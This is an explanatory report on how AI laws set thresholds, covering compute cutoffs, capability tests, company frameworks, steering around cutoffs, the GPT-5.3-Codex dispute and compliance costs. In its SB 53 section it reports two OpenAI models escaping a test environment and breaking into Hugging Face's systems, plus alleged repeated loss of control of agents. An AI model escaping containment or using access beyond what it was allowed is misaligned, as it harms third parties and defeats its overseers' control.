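A fixed compute threshold can become too high to cover every model with a known dangerous capability, because newer models can have that capability with less compute. At the same time, it can become too low for a regulator that wants to examine only the most advanced models.

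Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall depends on what makes a model dangerous. Suppose a model can find security flaws in old hospital software. That ability is as dangerous in a small model as in a large one, so the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient. Once hospitals have fixed the flaws, the ability matters less, and the threshold could rise. It should also rise if the main worry is new abilities that nobody has yet examined. Heim and Koessler give reasons for moving the threshold in each direction and do not claim to know which will prove stronger.

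The European Union has not settled where to set its compute threshold either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it periodically, and notes that the AI Act has no formula for adjusting it. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so.

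Drift also limits how long a filter applied to frontier models can help. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) was six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities in October 2026. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that in 2025 the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less. A regulator that spots a dangerous ability in the first model to have it may therefore have only months to prepare before the ability is available to anyone.

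### How many models are above each line?

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028 developers will have released 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. These ranges are 90% intervals, with middle estimates of 165 and 81.

The forecast starts from the world's total AI compute, which it assumes will grow about fourfold a year. It assigns 30–40% of that compute to training models for release and divides this share among models of different sizes. In past data, the models in each size band used roughly ten times as much compute in total as those in the band ten times smaller. The number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP grows by more each year, with middle estimates of 32 new models in 2026 and 48 in 2028.

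When Kumar and Manning applied the method to 2020–2023, the true counts fell inside their ranges. This is a weak test because they built the method with data from those same years. They also warn that their database leaves out many less prominent models, so their middle estimates are probably too low.

The forecast looks reasonable so far. It predicted 32 to 64 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2025, and by the middle of that year Epoch AI had listed 33, plus 22 more that it could not rule out. Epoch's list stops there, so the forecast for 2026 can only be checked roughly. It predicts 51 to 119 models above 10²⁵ by the end of this year, which is consistent with Bertuzzi's report that tens more would soon pass the EU's threshold. It also predicts zero to five models above 10²⁷, which is consistent with the largest known training run being half that size.

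Kumar and Manning forecast that 12 to 38 models will exceed the 10²⁶ compute threshold by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 by the start of 2027, and between 10 and 80 under less likely scenarios. Both forecasts draw on the same database, so their agreement adds little evidence that either is right.

Outsiders find it hard to count the models above a compute threshold because companies often keep their compute figures secret. Only nine of the 33 estimates on Epoch's list are labeled "high-precision". In Epoch AI's *AI Models*, a larger database, a "speculative" estimate can be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction. A model with a speculative estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP might be below the EU's threshold or far above California's. Developers know their own figures, but regulators mostly have to rely on what developers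 report.

A cutoff that moves with the largest training run would keep the number of covered models steadier than a fixed one would. Kumar and Manning's middle forecast is that 14 to 16 new models a year will fall within a factor of ten of the largest run, with no upward trend through 2028. Van der Geest (2025) also favours a moving standard in *Bigger Might Not Be Better*, though she would compare models by performance.

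The disadvantage of a moving cutoff is that it rises while the compute needed to reach a given dangerous ability falls. Suppose the most worrying ability of today's models takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to reach, and the compute used in the largest training run keeps growing fivefold a year. The table shows how long each cutoff would keep covering newly trained models with that ability.

| Cutoff | Models covered, from Kumar and Manning's forecast | If efficiency improves 3-fold a year | If it improves 20-fold a year |
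|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 103–306 in total by the end of 2028 | About 3½ years | 16 months |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 45–148 in total by the end of 2028 | 18 months | 6 months |
| A tenth of the largest run | 14–16 new ones a year | 10 months | 6 months |

The moving cutoff is the easiest to administer, but it is also the first to stop covering models known to be dangerous. It therefore suits laws meant to give early warning of new abilities, but not laws meant to control existing ones.

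### Would a 10²⁵ line sweep in start-ups?

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, raised the opposite worry in October 2026 about a draft federal bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill's threshold was 10²⁵ FLOP, and he wrote that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post partly reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He repeated the objection on November 30. The threshold is about a hundred times below the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

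Sacks is right about the direction of costs. Heim and Koessler's $7 million training run would cost about $2.6 million by late 2026 if rental prices had fallen in line with the 49% yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar that Epoch reports. At the same rate, it would cost about $1.2 million by the end of 2028, which many start-ups could afford.

The claim that the threshold would cover "most of Silicon Valley" is much harder to support, at least for this decade. The 33 models on Epoch's 2025 list came from twelve organisations, most of them giants such as Google, Huawei and Saudi Aramco. At the same ratio, 165 models would come from about 60 developers worldwide, and 306 from about 110. The numbers could be higher, since the forecast misses less prominent models. But most AI start-ups build products on other companies' models, so the threshold would cover them only if the bill also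 counted light modifications as development.

A model trained with a hundredth of the frontier's compute may still be dangerous. If efficiency has improved threefold a year, 10²⁵ FLOP in late 2026 achieves roughly what 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP did when GPT-4 came out in March 2023, which is almost thirty times GPT-4's estimated compute. Sacks's comparison with today's best models shows that such a model is no longer advanced, but not what it can do.

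Legislators who want to spare start-ups can add a revenue cutoff, as California did, without changing the compute threshold. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended simple rules with start-up exemptions in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture*. Regulatory capture means that an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests. In August 2026 David Sacks accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, replied that many industries thrive under safety regulation and that licensing need not lead to capture.

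### Abilities that training compute does not reveal

A model can do more if it has more computing power while it runs. Suppose it solves a programming problem in 5% of attempts, and an automatic check can recognise a correct solution. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, even though the training compute is the same. Repeated attempts help less when answers are hard to check.

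Ansari suggests that a task that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training when a model answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ when the model can reason at length or try many times. He also points out that tools and memory can turn a modest model into a powerful agent. None of the compute thresholds he reviews counts the computation a model uses when it runs.

High running costs give some protection because few people can afford to use an expensive capability often, but that protection is fading. Epoch estimates that the cost of running models at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. It also found in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

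Improvements after the main training run cause a similar problem. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that they can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Yet in 2024 fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much compute as the main run, so adding it to the total, as the EU and California do, would hardly have changed which models exceeded the threshold. Fine-tuning's share has grown since, because reasoning models need much more reinforcement learning.

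Compute triggers can also miss small specialised models. ESM3, which designs proteins, took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still designate it individually as a model with systemic risk. The Commission would first have to classify ESM3 as a general-purpose model, although its guidelines use the ability to generate language as a criterion.

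President Biden's executive order set a separate threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained on biological sequences. ESM3 used ten times that much compute. But separate thresholds work only for fields that someone has thought to list. The American chemical rules, for example, never listed ammonium nitrate.

No plausible compute threshold would cover van der Geest's example, a simple program that the Dutch tax agency used to look for benefit fraud, with dual nationality among its inputs. The program wrongly flagged thousands of families, many of whom had to repay money they did not owe. Heim and Koessler would leave such cases to rules on use, because the danger lay in how the agency used the program.

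### Why Newsom vetoed SB 1047

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he warned that small, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, or more so, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, so strict standards would apply even to a large model's most basic functions. Transformer reported that he asked whether regulators should instead evaluate a system's actual risks, regardless of its cost and computing power.

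He complained that the bill covered too few models and demanded too much of those it did cover. Transformer replied to the first complaint that a regulator cannot know a model's risks without testing it, and that testing every new model would crush start-ups. Regulators therefore need a filter to decide which models to test, and the alternatives, such as user numbers, track performance less closely or become available too late.

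A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold as the bill he had rejected and so does no more about small models. But its duties were much lighter, and Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* describes liability for catastrophic harm as the most controversial part of the earlier bill. Newsom probably cared at least as much about how heavy the duties were as about what triggered them.

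### Letting test results decide

Capability tests measure ability directly, so they could in principle catch a small but dangerous model and clear a large but harmless one. The leading companies' safety frameworks rely on such tests. A law that did the same would need a clear threshold and a trustworthy tester.

Capability thresholds are mostly written in words, not numbers. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires strong safeguards once a model can give "meaningful" help to novices in making known biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic's threshold was whether a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical training. Two careful experts could disagree about whether the same results meet either threshold. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major regulatory framework has defined acceptable risk in measurable terms. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) reports that, under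 the EU's code of practice, companies write their own criteria for accepting a risk and must show the AI Office their full framework within five business days of confirming it.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model was above its threshold for help with weapons, but it could no longer rule this out, so it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. A legislature would have to decide in advance whether a duty begins only once someone has proved a dangerous ability or as soon as the developer can no longer rule it out. When the evidence is uncertain, the first rule favours release and the second favours caution. The EU's presumption above 10²⁵ FLOP works in the second way, since the company must supply the evidence for an exemption.

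Developers still run or commission most of the tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that most outside assessments rely on public information. When developers grant deeper access, they can strongly influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors publish. The paper sets out four levels of assurance and places the best current practice at the lowest. At the two highest levels, auditors would rely much less on what the company told them, but nobody yet knows how to carry out such audits. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, a US executive order of June 2026 set up government evaluation of frontier models, but only for companies that volunteer.

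Test results can also understate what a model can do, so a low score is weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger.

### How companies have changed their own thresholds

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safeguards. The third version, from February 2026, no longer commits the company to keeping that promise whatever its rivals do. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and has committed to publishing regular reports on its models' risks.

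Anthropic's explanation was partly that the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected, because models came close to them without clearly crossing. It also said that governments had acted slowly, and that one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone, such as security against the most capable state hackers. Critics thought Anthropic was relaxing its rules as they began to constrain it. Both accounts could be true, since an ambiguous threshold is easier to abandon.

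In 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protection. Such clauses make one company's safeguards depend on those of its least careful competitor. A law can remove that dependence by binding every company. But SB 53 lets a large developer rewrite its own framework, so a company in California could still make a similar adjustment.

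*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* finds another gap in the frameworks, which set out what a developer must do as its models improve but include little about who may then use the most dangerous abilities. The paper proposes using the same thresholds to decide who gets access.

### Judging the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 that companies are a better target for regulation than models. Their $1 billion spending trigger does not depend on how a company divides its computing power between training models and running them. A single set of duties could cover a company's public chatbot, a small reasoning model like o1-mini, and an unreleased system that helps to build the next model. Regulating companies would probably also reduce the regulator's caseload, since the 33 models on Epoch's list come from only twelve organisations.

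*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Ball and Ramakrishnan co-wrote with many others, adds that risk comes from a company's software, hardware and management together. A model that passes every test might still be dangerous because the company protects it badly against theft, and an auditor who looked only at the model would miss this.

The first objection to company triggers is that they are inaccurate. Transformer argues that even the money spent on a particular model predicts its performance less well than training compute does, and a company's total research budget is a still less direct measure. A company that spends heavily may have only harmless models, while a small laboratory may catch up cheaply by copying methods that others paid to discover. Van der Geest objects that compute thresholds already let regulators concentrate on a few dominant firms and neglect other harms, and a spending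 cutoff would do the same.

Cutoffs based on company spending also become outdated, and faster than the nominal cutoffs in banking. Epoch estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, so it might have been below Ball and Ramakrishnan's cutoff that year, even though it was already one of the leading developers. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent nearly $10 billion. The same spending also achieves much more over time. If chips improve by 49% a year and training methods threefold, about $220 million of computing next year would achieve what $1 billion achieves now.

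A legislature can combine the two kinds of trigger by requiring both or either, and the choice determines which companies the law covers. California's heavier duties apply only when both the model and the company are above a cutoff, so a start-up with one enormous model is exempt, as is a rich company with many small ones. If exceeding either cutoff were enough, the law would cover both companies, along with every large company that had trained no frontier model.

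## Are AI companies steering around the cutoffs?

The best-documented case of a company designing around an AI cutoff involves chips rather than models. A chip's specifications are public, so anyone can see how close it comes to a legal limit. Few developers publish their models' training compute, so it is much harder to tell whether any of them has limited it to stay below 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Nvidia's chips for China

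In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that reached both a cutoff for processing speed and a cutoff of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both. Within weeks the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it adapted its next chip, the H100, in the same way to make the H800.

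The redesign was legal, and Nvidia was open about it. Slower links hinder large training runs, where thousands of chips constantly exchange data, but buyers could tolerate them. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3, one of the strongest open models of late 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023 the department dropped the data-exchange cutoff and began judging chips by a score for total processing performance and a measure of performance density. This put both Chinese versions over the new cutoff. A lower tier required clearance before export to China for many chips scoring between 2,400 and 4,800. Nvidia's next chip for that market, the H20, scored 2,368. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a cutoff, "I'm going to control it the very next day". The government required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, then let sales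 resume later that year.

Moving the cutoff did not solve the problem of enforcing it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the export controls themselves give officials no way to check who is using a chip after the sale, or to detect that it has passed through a third country.

Nvidia had an unusually strong motive to stay below the line. China accounted for about 20–25% of its data-centre revenue at the time, and a chip above the line needed a licence that the government would probably refuse. A developer whose model crosses a compute cutoff only takes on extra duties and can still sell the model.

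### Telegram's user count

The EU's Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties, such as yearly risk assessments and independent audits, on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Platforms count their own users and must publish the figure every six months. In February 2024 the messaging service Telegram reported 41 million. That August it gave no number, saying only that it had "significantly fewer" than 45 million. The Financial Times reported that the European Commission was looking into whether Telegram had understated its user numbers.

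Telegram's worldwide total had risen from 900 million in March to 950 million in July. If its EU figure had grown at the same rate, it would have reached about 43 million, which is below the cutoff but not "significantly" below it. Telegram also counts only the parts of its service that it thinks the Act treats as a platform, such as public channels, and leaves out private messaging. The Commission can designate a platform using its own estimate, but it had not done so with Telegram by the end of 2025. The missing number is suspicious, but it doesn't prove Telegram was above the cutoff.

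The fashion retailer Zalando openly argued that only customers who had seen goods from outside sellers should count towards the 45 million cutoff, and put their number at about 30 million. But it could not show which customers those were, so in September 2025 the EU's General Court let the Commission count all 83 million. A company near a cutoff therefore has a reason to keep good records, at least where the courts resolve doubts against it.

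### Who would train a smaller model?

A developer that shrinks a training run gives up some capability but also saves money on compute. Suppose that each doubling of compute adds the same amount to a model's commercial value, and that the developer had planned to spend up to the point where the last dollar just paid for itself. Let *B* be the planned compute budget and *r* the planned compute divided by the cutoff. Stopping at the cutoff loses *B* ln *r* in value and saves *B*(1 − 1/*r*) in spending, so the net loss is

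*B* × (ln *r* − 1 + 1/*r*).

If Heim and Koessler's costs have fallen as chips have improved, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $26 million in late 2026. At that price, California's cutoff gives these figures:

| Planned training compute | Planned budget | Net loss from stopping at 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $29 million | $0.13 million |
| 1.29 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $34 million | $1 million |
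| 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $52 million | $10 million |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $130 million | $105 million |

If crossing the cutoff triggered duties costing $1 million, only developers planning training runs of up to about 1.29 × 10²⁶ FLOP would prefer to stay below it. A developer planning the largest run in the table would lose about 105 times as much as it saved by staying below. The real loss would probably be greater, because the best model on the market attracts customers that the second-best does not.

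California's definition gives the leading companies even less reason to shrink a model. SB 53 covers anyone who has trained a model above the cutoff, so training a smaller model next would not exempt OpenAI or Anthropic. The EU assigns its duties model by model, so a company can decide with each new model whether to stay under the cutoff.

A follower also has the most to gain from staying under the EU's cutoff. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $2.6 million on the same assumptions, so $1 million in compliance costs would equal nearly 40% of the compute bill. Developers planning runs above the cutoff, up to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would do better to stop at it. They could also comply or keep the model out of the EU. A start-up that wants to impress investors may value a strong model more than this calculation assumes.

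### Looking for bunching in training compute

An economist could test for this by applying the bunching method to Epoch AI's database of models. The first difficulty is that few models fall near the cutoff. Kumar and Manning forecast about 15 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run, a range that includes California's cutoff. If these models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about nine in two years will fall between 5 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, and another nine between 10²⁶ and 2 × 10²⁶.

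Without any steering, each of these 18 models is equally likely to be on either side of the line, and chance alone would put 13 or more of them below it about 5% of the time. At least four of the nine models above the line would therefore have to move below it before the economist could be reasonably confident that developers were steering. If the duties cost $1 million, only about three would move even if every developer with a reason to steer did so, so the test would probably miss the steering.

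The test is more likely to work at the EU's cutoff. If models are as densely spaced there, all nine just above the cutoff would move below it, leaving 18 just below and none just above. That split would be very unlikely to arise by chance, provided the compute figures were accurate.

Most of Epoch's compute estimates are too imprecise to show whether companies are keeping models just below the cutoff. If 90% of its "speculative" estimates are within a factor of 30 of the true value in either direction, and errors are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, a model that really took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would appear above 10²⁵ about 46% of the time. A cluster of models just below the cutoff would therefore appear almost evenly split across it. Using only the "high-precision" estimates would avoid this problem, but only about a quarter of the models on Epoch's 2025 list have one. At that rate, a sample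 of 18 models would be reduced to about five. Even if all five were below the cutoff, that would happen by chance one time in 32 if models were equally likely to fall on either side.

Precise compute figures usually come from the developers, who have the most reason to understate them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, the US and the UK all lack an independent technical way to check reported compute. A cluster of reported figures just below 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore mean that developers had trained smaller models, or that they had underreported their compute, as many French employers underreported their workforce to stay at 49 workers.

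Comparing models from before and after a cutoff takes effect would help, as it did with the weights of Japanese cars. Researchers would have to measure each model against the frontier of its year, because compute is growing so fast that a cluster of models just below a cutoff could simply be matching the previous year's frontier. California may be a good test if its legislature passes AB 1, which would lower the state's cutoff to 10²⁵ FLOP. If companies are steering around the cutoff, models should then become scarcer just above 10²⁵ FLOP, but not at 3 × 10²⁵, for example, where no duty begins.

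The Commission is better placed than any outsider to run such a test. Providers of general-purpose models below the systemic-risk threshold must also record their training compute and report it to the EU's AI Office on request. The office could ask for the figures for models above and below the threshold and compare them with cloud companies' bills.

### Lobbying over the line

Companies can also try to move the cutoff, or change what counts towards it. In a 2022 paper that Time magazine later published, OpenAI told EU officials that "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system". It wanted the heaviest duties to depend on how customers used a model. The final AI Act kept general-purpose models out of the high-risk category, though it covered them in a separate chapter.

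Anthropic has argued for cutoffs that it would exceed. In July 2025 it proposed federal transparency rules for the largest developers, with example cutoffs of around $100 million in annual revenue or around $1 billion in research and capital spending. A company far above any plausible cutoff gains little from moving it, and may prefer that its closest rivals have the same duties.

The most detailed requests are in *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned 2025 submission in the German parliament's lobby register. It accepts training compute as an "imperfect" measure for now, partly because developers already have to track it to calculate their energy use. But it calls for raising the systemic-risk cutoff tenfold, to 10²⁶ FLOP, if possible before the duties began that August. That would have removed most of the 33 models on Epoch's list from the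 systemic-risk tier, but the Commission did not change the cutoff.

The submission also proposes changes to how compute is counted. It would exclude compute used to generate synthetic data (training text written by another model), on the ground that much of this text never reaches the final training run and nobody can separate out the part that does. It also proposes letting companies use "robust estimation methods", since no standard method exists. Both proposals are reasonable on engineering grounds, but they would give a company near the cutoff more say over which side it was on.

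A further proposal would let companies choose a capability test instead of the compute cutoff. The EU's draft code of practice already offered some relief for models derived from one that had been through the full safety process, if they did not outscore the original on any leading benchmark of general ability. The submission would require this only in a majority of relevant categories, and it suggests six, including software engineering and the ability to act autonomously. A modified model could then beat the original in those two, which matter most for hacking, and still pass by doing no better in the other four. The draft had other safeguards, such as requiring that the developer not expect the changes to make the model more capable, but the benchmark test would have lost much of its value.

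The submission's best argument is that developers might avoid "minor safety modifications" to stay below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. The Commission had considered adding the compute for a modification to the compute for the original model, and placing the modified model in the upper tier if the total passed that threshold. A model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could then cross it after a small extra round of training to make it refuse dangerous requests. The Commission's one-third rule largely removes this problem for companies that adapt someone else's model. The original developer still faces it, because later training counts towards its own total.

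### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

With a capability trigger, a company can argue about whether its model has met the condition. OpenAI did so in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It rated the model "High" for hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework, a safety policy the company wrote itself. OpenAI explained in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for the release, that it had no definitive evidence of such ability. It could not rule the ability out, however, because the model was the first to pass the company's cutoffs on all three of its hacking tests. In one test, a set of attacks on simulated networks, the model completed 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor.

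The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, according to Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026). The group said OpenAI's framework required special safeguards once a model reached "High", to stop it from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

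The system card has evidence for both sides. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. Testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still producing new findings after tens of hours on hacking tasks. But the model solved none of the challenges in a set of multi-stage attacks designed by the security company Irregular.

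OpenAI used a different standard of proof for each half of its trigger. It treated the model as capable at hacking because it could not rule this out, but treated it as lacking autonomy because it had not seen proof otherwise. If it had applied the first standard to both, it would have needed the safeguards. OpenAI said its monitoring of the model's use inside the company worked only after the fact and was not adequate as a formal safeguard.

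SB 53 would have allowed OpenAI to change the requirement publicly. Instead, OpenAI used the document that reported the "High" rating to explain what it had originally meant. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, reported no ruling when she returned to the dispute in July. By then a more serious dispute had arisen over two newer OpenAI models, which had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They reportedly worked on their own for days, so it is hard to argue that they lacked long-range autonomy. The incident doesn't show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in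 February, however.

Several safety experts thought the newer models had reached "Critical", the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston agreed, on a plain reading of the definition, but saw room for dispute. The definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and the ones the models had exploited might not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models had reached the level.

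The legal status of these promises is also unclear. Fortune's February article described the Preparedness Framework as binding, but its July article called it voluntary. In May, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy SB 53. The conduct alleged in February could breach the law's duty to follow a framework only if OpenAI was using the Preparedness Framework to satisfy SB 53 at the time. OpenAI reportedly based its defence on the document's wording, not on whether the document was binding.

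The new framework soon led to another accusation. In it, OpenAI had promised to assign each new model one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control, with different safeguards for each tier. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the Midas Project's finding that OpenAI had assigned no tiers to any of its three major releases since May, the latest being GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, and had rated Astra "Critical" for hacking, but that framework has no category for loss of control. The missing tiers are harder to excuse than an ambiguous phrase, because outsiders cannot tell which safeguards a model needs without them.

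California did sue OpenAI, but over the attack on Hugging Face. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed the company in late September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and filed the suit on November 16 (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of ignoring its own policies and misleading the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that the company admitted to losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing.

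The two laws cited at the top of the complaint are California's statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance. The unfair competition statute lets the state rely on breaches of other laws, so a breach of SB 53 could still support the case. But neither statute has a cutoff for compute, revenue or capability, so the state can sue OpenAI under them without first proving that a model was "High" or "Critical".

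## What does each design cost those who must comply?

Developers above a capability cutoff have to pay for compliance, and so does every deployer under an unconditional duty. The burden depends on how much of the cost grows with the size of the business.

### Fixed and variable costs

Suppose an AI law costs every firm €30,000 a year for legal advice, record-keeping and training. That is 6% of revenue for a firm earning €500,000 and 0.06% for one earning €50 million. If both firms have a profit margin of 10% before this cost, the law takes 60% of the small firm's profit and 0.6% of the large one's. A cost that rises with the number of decisions falls more evenly on small and large firms. If explaining a rejection costs €20, a landlord who rejects ten applicants a year pays €200, and one who rejects ten thousand pays €200,000.

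Colorado's 2026 act imposes both fixed and per-case costs. A deployer pays once to write a notice and set up a way to correct data, then pays again for each explanation and review. To help small firms without setting a size cutoff, a state can reduce the fixed costs, for example by publishing a model notice that anyone can copy.

Developers of large models also face mostly fixed costs. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated what testing, documentation and quality management would cost under a strict draft from the European Parliament. Its estimates add up to about €820,000 for a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, €980,000 at 10²⁵ and €1.4 million at 10²⁶. Compliance costs therefore grow by about 70% while compute grows a hundredfold.

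The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter rules, called these costs negligible, at 0.42% of the total investment in a model at 10²⁵ FLOP. But it counted the full price of the chips, which a developer can reuse for later models. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips for a final training run of that size would cost $7 million, and the same compliance bill would be about 15% of that. Their figure leaves out staff and earlier experiments, so the true share is probably between the two percentages.

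### Why middle-sized firms spend the largest share

In American payroll data, the smallest firms do not spend the largest share of their budgets on compliance, though they would if all compliance costs were fixed. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) scored 19,636 job tasks by how closely they relate to regulation and applied the scores to a government survey of about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. The average firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on compliance by a narrow definition, and 3.33% by a broad one that includes tax.

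The share of the wage bill that firms spend on compliance rises with size up to about 500 employees, then falls. At around that size, the share is 47% higher than at the smallest firms and 18% higher than at the largest. The pattern also appears in comparisons of firms within an industry and of the same firm over time. The version Trebbi and Zhang published in the *Review of Financial Studies* has the same percentages.

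The economists attribute the rise to exemptions for small firms, and the fall to large firms' use of specialists who handle compliance for the whole company. They found no evidence that lighter enforcement explains the pattern. The low figure for small firms therefore does not mean they could comply cheaply without their exemptions.

The study probably also understates what small firms pay, because it leaves out one-off set-up costs and fees for outside lawyers and accountants. In surveys, outside advisers account for only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, but a ten-person firm without a compliance officer may well depend on them more. The government survey also excludes the owners of unincorporated businesses, who often do the paperwork themselves.

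Exempting only the smallest firms leaves the largest relative burden on those that have outgrown the exemption but cannot yet afford specialists. Colorado's 2024 act, which set its cutoff at 50 employees, would have had this effect. The EU's relief for small mid-caps extends to firms with fewer than 750 employees, so it covers those with the largest relative burden. But the difference in burden is modest. By the narrow definition, a 500-employee firm spends only about half a percentage point more of its wage bill on compliance than a tiny firm does. A legislature that raised a cutoff to remove that difference would also exempt much more of the activity it wanted to regulate.

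### What Europe's data protection law cost

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is the best-studied digital duty that applies to nearly everyone. It covers almost any organisation that handles the personal data of people in the EU, from a hospital to a lone app developer. Organisations with fewer than 250 employees need not keep records of how they process data, unless the processing is risky, involves sensitive data or is more than occasional. Few employers are fully exempt from keeping records, because running a payroll counts as more than occasional processing.

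Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave and that launches fell by half in the following quarters. Their model implies that, in the long run, consumers lose about a third of the value they get from apps. The study relies mainly on comparing the store before and after May 2018, so some of the measured effect could come from other changes at that time. The missing launches may matter more than the departures, since nobody can predict which new app will become popular.

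In a 2018 working paper, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that after the GDPR took effect, the number of weekly venture capital deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the United States, and the average deal shrank by 39.6%. Comparing the EU with the United States controls for worldwide swings in investment. But the paper covers only the GDPR's first few months, when some investors may have been waiting to see how strictly regulators would apply it.

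The GDPR also favoured large suppliers, at least briefly. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 websites' use of outside technology vendors, such as advertising and analytics companies. A week after the law took effect, the sites used 15% fewer vendors for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small vendors, so market concentration rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained share. Both changes had faded by the end of 2018.

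None of these studies puts a value on the privacy people gained. Some of the costs they count are intended effects of the law, since legislators wanted websites to share less data with trackers. Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz found that a company collecting data from online travel sites could observe 12.5% fewer consumers after the GDPR took effect, which suggests that many people used their new right to refuse.

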